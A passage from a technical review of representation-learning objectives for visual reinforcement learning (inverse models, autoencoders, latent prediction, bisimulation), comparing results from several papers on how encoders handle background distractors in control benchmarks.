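The results for the simulated arm fit the claim about goals well. When the arm's target changed position, the inverse model's error was 100 times the autoencoder's. The results for the car fit less well, because the plain autoencoder did almost as badly as the inverse model. This may be because the car and its target are less prominent in the image than the arm and its button.

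The table does not support the claim that forward models usually encode the robot. The forward model had the highest error on all three tasks with a fixed target, where the robot's position was all it had to encode. On the car task, its error was about 27 times the inverse model's. The forward model predicted the next latent, and the paper describes no safeguard against collapse, so its latents may have lost most of their information.

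According to the paper's appendix, only the real-arm data contained distractors. On those data the autoencoder's error was about a third of the inverse model's, which goes against the claim that distractors harm autoencoders more than they harm dynamics models. The paper has no other measurement with distractors, so it contains no evidence for the claim. But this result comes from a single dataset with a large arm, and Lamb and colleagues' later experiment, with a television and flashing lights behind a real arm, had the opposite result.

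In *Decoupling Feature Extraction from Policy Learning*, Raffin, Hill and colleagues (2019) compared ways of encoding both the robot and the target in the latent. They trained 200-number latents on 20,000 images from random behaviour, then trained policies on the frozen latents. One method, Combination, applied reconstruction, reward prediction and an inverse loss to all 200 numbers. Another, Splits, applied reconstruction and reward prediction to 198 numbers and the inverse loss to the other two. The table gives results for a simulated wheeled robot seen from above, with correlations for the horizontal and vertical coordinates.

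| Latent | Robot correlations | Target correlations | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 243.7 |
| Supervised with true positions | 0.69, 0.73 | 0.60, 0.61 | 243.9 |
| Untrained network | 0.59, 0.54 | 0.50, 0.42 | 201.5 |
| Autoencoder | 0.50, 0.54 | 0.20, 0.25 | 230.3 |
| Combination | 0.95, 0.96 | 0.22, 0.20 | 216.8 |
| Splits | 0.98, 0.98 | 0.61, 0.73 | 237.8 |

The autoencoder seems to have encoded the target poorly, yet its policy earned 230, against 244 for a policy given the true state. This is probably because the measure uses only the latent number that correlates best with each coordinate. In these experiments, an autoencoder needed more than ten numbers to encode a two-dimensional position properly, and changing one number could move both the robot and the target in the reconstruction. A policy can combine information from many numbers, so a low correlation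 doesn't mean the target is missing.

Untrained networks also did well. On the arm task with a changing target, a policy using random features earned 4.1 out of 5, compared with 4.2 for the true state, 3.4 for the autoencoder and 3.7 for Splits. Raffin and colleagues suggest that random features preserve enough information when the images are simple. If so, success on these tasks is weak evidence that a training objective helps.

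Removing one loss at a time helps show which losses make the state encode the target. On a similar car task, adding reward prediction to the autoencoder raised the target correlations from 0.24 and 0.23 to 0.70 and 0.46. Adding a separate inverse part instead raised the robot correlations from about 0.5 to 0.94, but the target correlations only to 0.37 and 0.40. With reward prediction and a separate inverse part but no decoder, the target correlations were 0.48 and 0.67, and the policy earned a reward of 211 after two million steps, compared with 138.5 for the autoencoder.

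The losses were not fully independent, even with separate parts, because they all trained the same underlying network. When the reconstruction weight was ten times the other weights, Splits behaved like a plain autoencoder, and its reward fell from 225 to 177.

### A falling fruit

In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) tested how well a policy learns from an encoder trained with an inverse loss alone when the target moves, which the experiments above did not measure. They used a game in which a paddle has to catch a falling fruit. They trained encoders on 50,000 random transitions, froze them and then trained policies on the latents. With the inverse loss, the policy learned more slowly and ended with a lower return, and a decoder could not accurately locate the fruit from the latents. The gap widened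 when the background contained ten coloured circles, redrawn at every step.

They also prove that an inverse objective is not sufficient for control in general, even if the latent must also predict the current reward. The latent can still omit information that matters only for later rewards. Suppose an agent stands at a fork where a sign shows which path leads to a reward. The agent earns nothing at the fork whatever the sign shows, and its action can be inferred from its movement, so a latent that omits the sign can minimize both losses.

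A forward objective did well in every version of the game. Rakelly and colleagues prove that a latent is sufficient for any reward function if it maximises

$$I(z_{t+1};\, z_t, a_t)$$

the information that the current latent and action give about the next latent. Such a latent has to keep everything predictable, including irrelevant things. The theorem assumes an encoder that really attains the maximum, which a latent with too little room cannot do. With the circles redrawn at every step, the background also offered nothing still for the latent to encode in place of the fruit.

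### A light that changes at random

The fruit falls predictably, but *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* covers the harder case of an object whose next value is a coin flip. The main scene is a 12-by-12-pixel greyscale image. A 3-by-3-pixel patch in the corner is either on or off, and the background is a predictably moving wave pattern. In the exogenous, relevant version, the patch changes at random and the agent earns a reward of 1 if its action matches the patch. Other versions let the action change the patch, remove the patch's effect on reward, or do both, so the same object fills all four cells of the grid of controllability and relevance.

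Pendharkar trained the same encoder with six objectives and used a linear probe to read the patch from the latent. Guessing gives 0.50.

| Objective | Controllable, relevant | Controllable, irrelevant | Exogenous, irrelevant | Exogenous, relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Latent prediction | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Latent prediction with actions | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
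| Latent prediction with an inverse head | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Inverse dynamics, actions mostly correct | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Latent prediction with reward | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

Only the objective with reward distinguished relevant patches from irrelevant ones. Reconstruction kept the patch in every version, which was easy with 128 latent dimensions for 144 pixels. In a real camera image, a traffic light may cover too few pixels for an autoencoder to keep it.

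The accuracy in the inverse-dynamics row depends heavily on the data. In those runs the agent usually chose the correct action, so its actions revealed the state of the patch. When it acted at random, accuracy on the exogenous, relevant patch fell to 0.52. For the same reason, an inverse model trained on recordings of competent drivers could encode traffic lights, and one trained on biased data can encode distractors.

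The result for latent prediction supports a weaker claim than the paper's title suggests. In the main scene, latent prediction encoded the predictable waves and dropped the patch in every cell, even when the patch was controllable and the predictor received the action. The experiment therefore doesn't show that being exogenous made the difference. Unpredictability mattered in a second scene, of 32 by 32 pixels, where the probe read the patch perfectly when it never changed and with an accuracy of 0.61 when it changed at random. Enlarging the latent from 16 to 1,024 numbers raised accuracy in the main scene only from 0.51 to 0.56.

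Adding reward labels to 2% of the 20,000 transitions (400 labels) raised accuracy to 0.77, and labelling 5% (1,000 labels) raised it to 1.00. But in this task the action and reward together reveal exactly what the patch showed, so each reward is in effect a label for the patch. Most rewards are less direct. A driving score, for example, depends on speed, steering and other traffic as well as on the lights, so learning about the lights from it would probably take many more labels.

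These results don't contradict Rakelly and colleagues' theorem about forward objectives. The theorem assumes that the reward is a function of the state, so whether the agent acted correctly has to be part of a later state, and the current light helps predict that state. In Pendharkar's scene, the reward never appears in the image, and nothing in the next image depends on the current patch. Real tasks lie between these two cases. Driving through a red light sometimes has visible consequences, but usually it has none.

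### Bisimulation

Two observations are bisimilar, meaning equivalent for an agent, if every action earns the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to equivalent situations. The rewards must therefore match now and at every later step, so bisimulation also distinguishes observations that differ in the sign at the fork.

Exact equivalence is too strict for camera images, so researchers use a distance instead:

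$$d(o_i, o_j) = \max_a \Big[(1-c)\,|R(o_i,a) - R(o_j,a)| + c\,W\big(P(\cdot \mid o_i,a),\, P(\cdot \mid o_j,a)\big)\Big]$$

where $c$ is between 0 and 1. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance over which one has to move probability to turn one distribution of next observations into the other. It measures this using $d$ itself, so the definition is recursive.

Suppose two images differ only in the colour of a building. Every action earns the same reward in both, and the next images again differ only in that colour, so this distance satisfies $d = c\,d$ and must be 0. If the images instead differ in a light that changes the reward of some action by 1 and is resampled at every step, the distance is $1-c$. If the light stays the same throughout a long episode, then $d = (1-c) + c\,d$, so $d = 1$. The distance is larger for lasting differences, but it is above zero even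 when the light is unpredictable.

The action-bisimulation distance of Rudolph and colleagues has the same recursive form as reward-based bisimulation, but it replaces the reward difference with a difference between inverse-model latents. If a light never changes what the agent's actions do, nothing in this distance requires the representation to separate red from green.

### Learning the distance from images

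Finding the maximum over actions is impractical for images and continuous actions. Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), the method of Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, uses the actions that the agent actually took. It draws pairs of recorded steps and trains the encoder to minimise

$$\Big(\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert_1 - |R_i - R_j| - \gamma\, W_2\big(\hat P(\cdot \mid \bar z_i, a_i),\, \hat P(\cdot \mid \bar z_j, a_j)\big)\Big)^2$$

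Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor for later rewards, and $\hat P$ is a learned forward model that outputs a Gaussian distribution over the next latent. Gaussians make the distance $W_2$ easy to compute. The bars mark latents that training treats as fixed. There is no decoder, so the size of an object in the image doesn't enter the loss.

Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on nine simulated control tasks, with ten runs each. With plain backgrounds, SLAC, a reconstruction-based agent, generally did best. With natural videos in the background, DBC did substantially better than both SLAC and versions of DBC that used a reconstruction or contrastive loss instead. When they averaged images whose latents were close together, the robot stayed sharp and the background blurred, so these images shared the robot's pose but not the scenery.

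A simulated highway is a better test of exogenous, relevant content because the agent has to avoid 20 other vehicles. The table gives averages over 100 episodes. SAC is a standard agent without a separate representation loss, and DeepMDP trains its latent to predict the reward and the next latent.

| | SAC | DeepMDP | DBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance driven (m) | 123 | 107 | 179 |
| Drives that reached 100 m | 12% | 17% | 24% |
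| Crash intensity | 4,604 | 1,958 | 2,673 |

DBC drove furthest but crashed harder than DeepMDP, although its crash intensity per metre was slightly lower, at about 15 against DeepMDP's 18. The reward may explain why collisions remained common. Each metre of progress added one point, while each newton-second of impact subtracted 0.0001 points. If the crash figures are totals per episode in those units, crashes reduced DBC's reward by about 0.3 points, compared with the 179 points it earned for distance. Other cars still affected the reward because a crash also ends or slows progress, but a latent learned from reward gives a hazard no more weight than the reward does.

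### The policy's own actions

Replacing the maximum with the agent's own actions changes which states the distance separates. In Pendharkar's task, a fully trained agent always matches the light and earns 1. The next light is random, so the distance between the two lights under this policy is zero. An agent that acts at random earns 1 half the time under either light, so the differences between its rewards also carry no information about the light. The original definition separates the two lights because it compares them under the same action. Pendharkar's calculated distance of 1.0 also holds only if the action is the same for both.

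Red and green traffic lights are less likely to merge, because waiting and driving earn different rewards. "Turn left" and "turn right" signs are more likely to merge, since obeying either one may earn the same reward. In practice, DBC's encoder is also trained through the agent's estimate of each action's value. That estimate depends on the sign, so this training favors keeping the sign in the representation.

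*Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) examined how much the distance loss itself contributes. It compared five behavioral metric methods with SAC and DeepMDP on 14 image-based and 20 other control tasks, under many kinds of noise. DBC consistently did worst, while SAC and DeepMDP did well. Those two performed almost as well with the greyscale video backgrounds common in earlier work as with plain ones.

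They then trained encoders on the distance loss alone and measured how close the latents were for the same task state under different noise. This loss was only marginally better than simpler objectives. Predicting the next latent and normalising the latents explained much of the best method's success on the tasks without images. This weakens the case for DBC's particular loss, but not for using reward, since DeepMDP also predicts reward. The noise never affected the task, so these tests measure only how well a method discards irrelevant content.

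### Bisimulation without reward

*JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a model that predicts latents. It starts from DINO-WM, which predicts the features of a frozen DINOv2 encoder, and adds a small trainable encoder that compresses those features about tenfold. It drops the reward from the distance so that the model can plan for goals it did not see in training. The loss then pushes the distance between two latents toward $\gamma$ times the distance between their predicted successors.

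Without reward, however, the distance has only one exact solution. If $D$ is the largest distance between any two latents, the definition requires $D \le \gamma D$. Since $\gamma$ is below 1, $D$ must be zero, which makes all observations equivalent. Toso and colleagues recognise that their loss permits this collapse, and add terms that keep the latents varied. These terms and the prediction loss must then determine what the latent keeps.

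The modified variance term also assumes that the direction of largest variance in the pretrained features mostly encodes background and layout, so it doesn't require the latent to vary along its own leading direction. With a standard variance term, the latents of identical states were still apart when their backgrounds differed. They moved closer together after training switched to the modified term. Much of the robustness may therefore come from treating the leading direction as irrelevant.

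The experiments changed the scene only at test time, with four new backgrounds and one set of moving dots. The table shows success rates in the original scene and the average relative loss across the five changes. Each condition had 50 trials. In PointMaze, a ball must reach a goal in a maze. The Push-T models trained on only 1,000 samples.

| Model | PointMaze, original | PointMaze, relative loss | Push-T, original | Push-T, relative loss |
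|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 0.80 | 21.5% | 0.48 | 47.6% |
| DINO-WM trained with varied backgrounds | 0.82 | 7.8% | not tested | not tested |
| JEPA-Bisim | 0.78 | −3.1% | 0.36 | 7.8% |
| JEPA-Bisim without pretrained features | 0.68 | 29.4% | not tested | not tested |

On Push-T, JEPA-Bisim did worse in the original scene but better on average in the changed scenes, where its success rate was about 0.33 against 0.25. Without pretrained features, it lost more than DINO-WM did on PointMaze.

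These tasks avoid the problem of exogenous goals because, as with LeWorldModel, the planner receives the goal as a separate image. The encoder has to represent the ball or the block, which the agent can move, but it doesn't have to find a target in the current scene. But a goal image cannot supply the current colour of a traffic light or the position of a pedestrian. With the reward removed, encoding these lowers the loss no more than encoding an irrelevant object that behaves the same way.

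### The cost of selecting by reward

A reward-based distance gives the agent no information until it finds a reward. While every recorded reward is zero, the argument about the largest distance also applies to DBC, and its loss is lowest when all latents are the same. This matters most in tasks with rare rewards, which are the tasks that made researchers want an additional objective. One later variant of DBC originally included an inverse model and an exploration bonus. The inverse model can at least keep the robot's position in the latents while the agent looks for its first reward.

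Rare hazards cause a related problem. If no recorded episode includes a reward that depends on a pedestrian, the estimated distance between a street with a pedestrian and one without is zero. Collecting such episodes on a real road is unacceptable, so the missing information has to come from simulation or human labels.

Selecting by reward can also discard what the next task needs. Zhang and colleagues prove that an exact bisimulation latent keeps everything that affects the reward, directly or through later states. The same latent therefore also works for a new reward that depends on the same things. In their experiments, an encoder trained on a simulated walking task also supported policies for standing and running. But they point out that it would not transfer to picking up objects, because objects have no effect on a reward for walking. Training with a decoder might have kept the objects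 in the latent if they were large enough, along with the rest of the room.

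## Results on control benchmarks, and with distractors not seen in training

Most of the results so far don't show whether a robot trained in one kitchen will work in another, because the encoders were tested on much the same scenery they were trained on. "Robust to distractors" can refer to success on any of three tests, and an agent can pass one and fail another.

| Test | Distractors at test time | Example |
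|---|---|---|
| Same distractors | the ones used in training | the same eight background videos throughout |
| New examples | unseen, but from the same source | 200 videos for training, another 50 for testing |
| New kinds | unlike anything in training | plain backgrounds in training, video in testing |

*CF-JEPA* used sliding rectangles in both training and testing, whereas JEPA-Bisim's new backgrounds appeared only at test time. Luo and colleagues criticize most earlier studies of learned distances for using only held-out greyscale videos. Such a test mixes two abilities, learning a task despite distractors and coping with new ones. Their own image-based experiments tested these separately, with 84 combinations of task and noise for the first and 56 for the second.

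### What training on clean scenes leaves undecided

Every loss discussed so far is an average over training images, so it constrains what the encoder does only on those images. For example, if an inverse model is trained with a plain wall in the background, its loss is the same whether or not the encoder would ignore a television there.

The three-patch scene shows how much this can matter. Suppose an inverse model trains on clean images, in which the background and the moving distractor always have their average brightness, so $b = d = 0$. The gradient for each background pixel's weight is proportional to that pixel's brightness, which is zero, so training never changes these weights. They keep their random starting values. If those values have a standard deviation of 0.01 and training brings the robot's total weight to 1, the latent on a test image with a varying background is

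$$z = r + w_b b, \qquad w_b \approx \pm 0.01\sqrt{5000} \approx \pm 0.71$$

On clean images, the latent equals $r$ and the inverse loss is zero. Once the background varies with variance 1, a linear probe explains only $1/(1 + 0.5)$, or 67%, of the robot's variance. A policy trained on the clean latent does worse than the probe because it isn't refit to the new images, so it responds to a change in the background as if the robot had changed.

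Penalising large weights would shrink the unused ones and solve the problem in this scene. It helps less in a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in the image. A filter that detects the edge of the robot's arm also responds to edges in a video behind the arm.

An encoder trained with distractors can still encode distractors it hasn't seen. Training with eight videos only requires it to ignore those eight. With many videos from one source, it will probably ignore others from that source too, because a model fitted to a large sample works on new draws from the same distribution. The cancellation proof for inverse models doesn't extend this any further, because it describes the best predictor for the training distribution and doesn't cover images that distribution never produces.

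### The Distracting Control Suite

*The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark that supports all three tests on the same six tasks: catching a ball in a cup, swinging up a pole on a cart, spinning an object with a finger, reaching a target, and making a simulated cheetah run and a simulated walker walk. In the original versions, the camera and scenery never change, so every change in the image reflects a change in the task. The suite varies the camera's position, the colours of all objects, and the background, which is taken from up to 60 videos. Each distractor can stay fixed for an episode (static) or change smoothly between frames (dynamic), and its strength can be adjusted.

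The agents learned from reward alone, using two standard algorithms (SAC and QT-Opt) with and without random cropping of the images, so the experiments don't compare representation objectives. They do show how much the results depend on the test.

The best agents averaged more than 800 points out of 1,000 on clean scenes. When these clean-trained agents were tested with distractors, their scores halved once the camera varied across a fifth of its possible range, or the colours across three fifths of theirs. They were far more sensitive to the background, where blending in a video at less than 10% opacity halved the score. A frozen frame lowered it about as much as a moving video.

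Training with distractors helped a lot with backgrounds, somewhat with the camera and hardly at all with colours. As the number of training videos grew, scores on those same videos (the same-distractor test) fell, while scores on 30 held-out videos (the new-example test) rose and then levelled off. A paper that reports only one of these tests could therefore conclude that adding videos helps or that it hurts, depending on the test.

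Distractors also lower scores more in combination than their separate effects would predict. The medium version of the benchmark uses eight videos and a fifth of the full range of camera and colour changes. In this version, QT-Opt with random cropping kept 52% of its clean score when only the camera moved, 91% when only the colours changed and 83% when only the video played. Multiplying these gives 39%, but it kept only 13% with all three at once. With all three distractors at this level, the best agents scored only slightly higher than one whose camera faced backwards.

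### DMC-VB: four kinds of pretraining on the same data

*DMC-VB* (Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct comparison of the objectives discussed here. Its datasets cover three walking and running tasks, for a walker, a cheetah and a humanoid, each recorded with no distractors, static distractors and dynamic distractors. The distractors came from the Distracting Control Suite's code, with synthetic videos of falling objects as backgrounds. Each dataset has a million steps from policies of a known skill level. The tests used new distractors from the same distribution as those in training.

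The recorded policies took the simulator's true state as input rather than the images, so their actions could not depend on the distractors. This is the condition under which exogenous content cancels from an inverse model's prediction.

Training had two stages. An encoder first learned a latent of 64 numbers from stacks of three frames, using one of these methods:

- a one-step inverse model;
- prediction of the next latent, given the action, with a slowly updated target encoder to prevent collapse;
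- an autoencoder;
- no training on the task at all, with features taken from the pretrained network DINO.

Ortiz and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a policy on the latents to copy the recorded actions (behavioural cloning). For the baseline, they skipped the first stage and trained the encoder and policy together by cloning. Each cell in the table gives the score with data from expert policies, followed by the score with data from policies about half as good.

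| Task | Distractors | Trained end to end | Inverse model | Autoencoder | DINO | Latent prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | none | 948 / 529 | 947 / 517 | 932 / 529 | 594 / 428 | 59 / 371 |
| Walker | static | 932 / 513 | 924 / 509 | 529 / 434 | 75 / 111 | 23 / 24 |
| Walker | dynamic | 913 / 524 | 883 / 518 | 294 / 369 | 33 / 33 | 33 / 41 |
| Cheetah | none | 861 / 460 | 824 / 458 | 543 / 462 | 254 / 4 | 155 / 189 |
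| Cheetah | static | 493 / 454 | 447 / 455 | 194 / 303 | 3 / 3 | 27 / 1 |
| Cheetah | dynamic | 329 / 417 | 250 / 420 | 228 / 278 | 120 / 17 | 13 / 32 |
| Humanoid | none | 587 / 406 | 428 / 388 | 57 / 205 | 36 / 117 | 24 / 84 |
| Humanoid | static | 103 / 288 | 74 / 270 | 14 / 59 | 8 / 17 | 1 / 2 |
| Humanoid | dynamic | 82 / 238 | 61 / 211 | 13 / 37 | 9 / 16 | 2 / 2 |

None of the four beat end-to-end training by more than the margin of error. The inverse model came close on the walker and the cheetah and fell behind on the humanoid. Averaged over the six expert datasets with distractors, end-to-end training scored 475, the inverse model 440, the autoencoder 212, DINO 41 and latent prediction 17. (All the scores lean slightly high, because each is the best of several evaluations during training.)

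The autoencoder's results show the effect of distractors most clearly in the table. On the walker, it matched the inverse model in clean scenes, then fell to 294 with dynamic distractors while the inverse model stayed at 883. The cheetah data from weaker policies show the same pattern. But on the expert cheetah data, the autoencoder was already far behind without distractors, so distractors cannot be its only problem there.

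Latent prediction and DINO did badly even on clean scenes, so their low scores are weak evidence about the effect of distractors. A decoder trained to recover the true state made larger errors with the latent-prediction encoder than with any other, which suggests that the encoder had partly collapsed or learned something useless. DINO takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, and Ortiz and colleagues padded their 64 by 64 images to that size, so the robot was tiny in the frame. Better-designed versions of both methods might still work.

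The inverse model probably didn't help because behavioural cloning also learns to predict actions from images. Every image here came with an expert action, so the end-to-end encoder received the same kind of supervision while being trained directly for the policy. Decoders trained on the frozen encoders support this reading. Decoders for the end-to-end and inverse encoders reconstructed the images worst and recovered the true state best, and both encoders had lost the background objects and the robot's colour. When Ortiz and colleagues lengthened the inverse model's horizon, its scores rose towards those of cloning. A distant future image reveals little about the present action, so the inverse model has to predict the action mainly from the present image, as cloning does.

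The comparison therefore favours predicting actions over reconstructing pixels, but it doesn't favour inverse models over behavioural cloning. On the expert humanoid data, the best policy trained on images with dynamic distractors scored only 82, compared with 780 for a policy trained on true states.

Pretraining did help when expert data were scarce. Ortiz and colleagues pretrained encoders on a full dataset of mediocre behaviour, then trained policies on 20 expert episodes. These policies did better than ones trained on the 20 episodes alone, especially with distractors. Merging the two datasets made cloning worse. But pretraining by cloning the mediocre behaviour worked about as well as pretraining with an inverse model.

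The benchmark also has seven mazes in which a four-legged robot must reach a green sphere, whose position is exogenous but relevant to the task. In these mazes, every form of pretraining reduced the score, and the agent with latent prediction never reached the sphere. Ortiz and colleagues also tested a variant that hid the sphere, pretraining on a million steps towards random goals and then training on ten episodes towards one fixed goal. Pretraining helped in this variant, and cloning was again the better method, although an earlier study had found an advantage for inverse models in such tasks.

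### InfoPower and RePo

Two earlier methods for online learning, in which the agent collects its own data, keep Dreamer's design but remove the decoder. Their results quantify how reconstruction fails as distractors grow.

Bharadhwaj, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2022), in *INFOrmation Prioritization through EmPOWERment in Visual Model-Based RL*, call their method InfoPower. It maximises the mutual information between the image and the latent, estimated with a contrastive loss, under a constraint:

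$$\max \sum_t I(o_t; z_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_t \big[\, I(a_{t-1}; z_t \mid z_{t-1}) + I(R_t; z_t) - \mathrm{KL}_t \,\big] \ge c_0$$

The first term in the constraint is the information that two successive latents give about the action between them, estimated with an inverse model. The second makes the latent predict reward. The third is Dreamer's penalty for latents that the forward model did not predict. The constraint prioritizes what the agent controls and what earns reward, whereas without it a small latent could fill up with any part of the image. The policy also receives a bonus for actions that the inverse model can recover, which encourages it to explore things it can move.

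The backgrounds were colour videos, 200 for training and 50 for testing. In one experiment, Bharadhwaj and colleagues varied the size of the video window on a task where a walker has to stand up. The table gives returns after a million steps.

| Method | Video covers 25% of the image | 39% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | 240 | 197 | 157 |
| DeepMDP | 340 | 300 | 212 |
| Deep Bisimulation for Control | 390 | 320 | 221 |
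| Dreamer with a contrastive loss | 590 | 550 | 485 |
| InfoPower | 650 | 644 | 624 |

As the video grew from a quarter of the image to all of it, Dreamer's return fell by 35% and InfoPower's by 4%. With full-size video, replacing Dreamer's decoder with a contrastive objective more than tripled its return, and InfoPower's other changes added less than that. None of the experiments removed only the inverse term from the encoder's training, so they don't show how much that term contributes by itself.

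InfoPower's advantage shrank with greyscale videos, where it scored about the same as Task Informed Abstractions on several tasks, including Walker Run (630 versus 602) and Cheetah Run (572 versus 579). On clean scenes, InfoPower matched Dreamer.

A harder distractor was a recording of the same kind of robot, moving behind the one the agent controlled. With this distractor, InfoPower scored 278 on Walker Walk and 207 on Cheetah Run, higher than every baseline tested but far below its scores of 980 and 810 without distractors. The recorded robot doesn't respond to the agent's actions, so in theory an inverse model can ignore it. But the encoder has to learn which of two similar figures is responding, and early in training it has little evidence to learn from.

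RePo, by Zhu, Gadipudi and colleagues (2023), in *RePo*, relies on reward instead of an inverse model. It trains the latent to predict rewards while limiting how much information the latent takes from the images:

$$\max \; \mathbb{E}\sum_t \ln p(R_t \mid z_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}_t \le \epsilon$$

This is Dreamer's objective without the image term, and with a penalty weight that training adjusts to keep the information below $\epsilon$. Encoding a video that changes unpredictably uses some of this limited information in every frame, while encoding a still background uses it mainly at the start of an episode. Neither helps to predict reward, so a tight enough limit excludes both. As the method's developers acknowledge, the learned model covers only the task it was trained on, which is a familiar drawback of objectives that select by reward.

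On six control tasks with video backgrounds, RePo learned faster and reached higher returns than Dreamer, Task Informed Abstractions, the Denoised MDP and three other methods. In another test, a wheeled robot had to cross a furnished room past two televisions playing random videos. After 15,000 steps of practice, the robot reached the goal in 62.5% of trials with RePo and in none with Dreamer. Three Realistic ManiSkill tasks placed a simulated robot arm in front of scans of real homes, which did not change during an episode. RePo mastered all three, while Dreamer used capacity to memorise the rooms and performed worse.

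### Comparisons since 2025

Both papers compared their methods with the original Dreamer, but in a large, newer study by Luo and colleagues, the best method on image tasks was RAP, which is also based on learned distances. Luo and colleagues also point out that earlier studies reported conflicting results for the same algorithms.

Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, report the highest average return so far on the Distracting Control Suite, significantly above earlier methods with and without learned models. Their method, VIBES, replaces Dreamer's image term with a comparison between two predictions of the next latent:

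$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t \Big[ \ln \frac{p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)}{p^*(z_{t+1} \mid o_{\le t}, a_{\le t})} + \ln p(R_t \mid z_t, a_t) \Big]$$

The model in the numerator predicts the next latent from the current latent and action, while an adversary in the denominator predicts it from every image and action so far. If the encoder discards information that helps predict the next latent, the adversary predicts more accurately, and training to close this gap pushes the encoder to recover that information.

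In the three-patch scene, encoding either distractor leaves the ratio in this comparison unchanged, because the latent and the full history predict a still background equally well and a fresh random draw equally badly. Freed and colleagues say that their theorems don't imply that the encoder discards distractors. The pressure to discard them comes from a bottleneck, a latent of fixed length to which the encoder adds a fixed amount of noise.

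On Realistic ManiSkill, VIBES's performance did not differ significantly from DreamerV3's, though VIBES used less than a third as many parameters. The original Dreamer had fallen short on tasks from that benchmark three years earlier, so a decoder evidently hurts performance there less than it used to. But the benchmark's rooms are static, and DreamerV3 still lost most of its return in StarWM's comparison with video backgrounds.

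StarWM's probes also show which details are lost first. When a shape's position was fixed and there was no video behind it, Zhang and colleagues could read its colour, form and size from DreamerV3's latent with 100% accuracy, even after 15 imagined steps. With random positions and video, accuracy fell almost to chance for form, as described earlier, but only to 99.7% for colour and 87% for size. We would expect this order from training on pixel error, because getting the form slightly wrong changes fewer pixels than getting the colour wrong.

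Models that predict latents can also do well with some kinds of distractors. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) trained a decoder on such a model's frozen latents and found the distractors almost entirely missing from imagined images of Push-T. In a task where an arm lifts a block, the distractor blocks were either missing or misplaced, and the paper attributes the misplacement to the decoder. This evidence consists of images rather than scores, but it fits the earlier finding that what such a model keeps depends on how the distractors change over time.

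### Distractors of an unfamiliar kind

None of these objectives trains the encoder to handle scenery unlike its training data. The remaining options are to train on more varied scenery, adapt the encoder after training, or change the image before encoding it.

*Dream to Generalize* (2025) trains only on clean data and adds self-supervised losses for the encoder and the world model. With distractions absent from training, its agent improved on earlier methods by 117% on six control tasks and by 14% on a set of robot-arm tasks. Stone and colleagues found that agents trained on clean data can lose half their score when a faint video is added, so the 117% gain may be over low scores, and the agent may still perform poorly.

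In its developers' tests, RePo's encoder was resilient to familiar variation but not to a large change of scenery. To adapt to such a change, they collect new images at test time and retrain only the image encoder, leaving the forward model and policy unchanged. The retrained encoder's outputs must lie within the range seen in training, but they need not occur with the same frequencies as in training, because a robot that is struggling in a new scene visits different states from one that has mastered the old scene.

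This constraint alone let the outputs collapse towards a single point. Zhu and colleagues prevented that with ten pairs of recordings, each showing the same movements in the old scene and the new one. On three tasks, agents trained with still backgrounds then recovered nearly all their performance with video backgrounds within 50,000 steps. Paired recordings are simple to make in a simulator, but for a real robot, someone would have to reproduce the same movements in both scenes.

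The third option doesn't require retraining the world model. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions*, worked with a robot arm that moves a green pepper from a cutting board to a pan. A policy proposes several plans, a world model (DINO-WM) predicts images of what each would do, and a vision-language model picks the best. The researchers then put a parcel, a kettle and a pressure cooker on the table, none of which were in the world model's training data. In the predicted images, the new objects melted or vanished over a few frames, and sometimes the model also predicted the pepper and the arm incorrectly. In one case it predicted success for a plan that would have missed the pepper.

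Their method, ReOI, uses that failure as a detector:

1. The world model predicts the outcome of a safe, familiar movement.
2. A vision-language model compares the first and fifth predicted frames and flags objects that have disappeared or become distorted.
3. Other networks cut those objects out of the real image and fill in the gaps.
4. The world model predicts the outcome of each plan from the edited image.
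5. The method pastes the objects back into every predicted frame, at the right depth.
6. The vision-language model rejects plans that would hit something and chooses among the rest.

The fifth step matters because these objects are not all distractors in the sense used here. Chen and colleagues call them that because the instructions don't mention them, but a pressure cooker in the arm's path is exogenous and still relevant, since it affects the best action. An encoder that had learned to ignore the cooker would be robust to its presence, but the arm could hit it. ReOI removes the cooker from the world model's input, because the model cannot handle it, and then pastes it back in for the part of the system that checks for collisions. The pasted cooker cannot react when the arm passes through it, but the checker rejects any plan in which that happens.

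| Method | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM alone | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Rejecting plans when the model is unreliable | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| ReOI | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Each figure comes from ten trials, and a difference as large as that between 7 successes and 2 would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Chen and colleagues also compared the predicted images with the real ones, after removing the unfamiliar objects from both. Structural similarity was 0.79 with ReOI and 0.63 without it (identical images score 1), so the unfamiliar objects had also made predictions about the familiar ones less accurate.

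ReOI handles only stationary objects, and it misses any unfamiliar object that the model happens to predict plausibly. Chen and colleagues had also tuned the decoder, which renders the predictions as images, on 80 recordings that included unfamiliar objects, so that component was not new to such scenes.

### Which objective suits which conditions

No single experiment has compared every objective while varying the distractor's size, predictability, relevance, novelty and link to the actions, so the table combines the studies that cover parts of this comparison. In the table, "inverse loss" refers to an inverse loss trained on recorded actions.

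| Condition | What the evidence favours | Main evidence | Direct comparison still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
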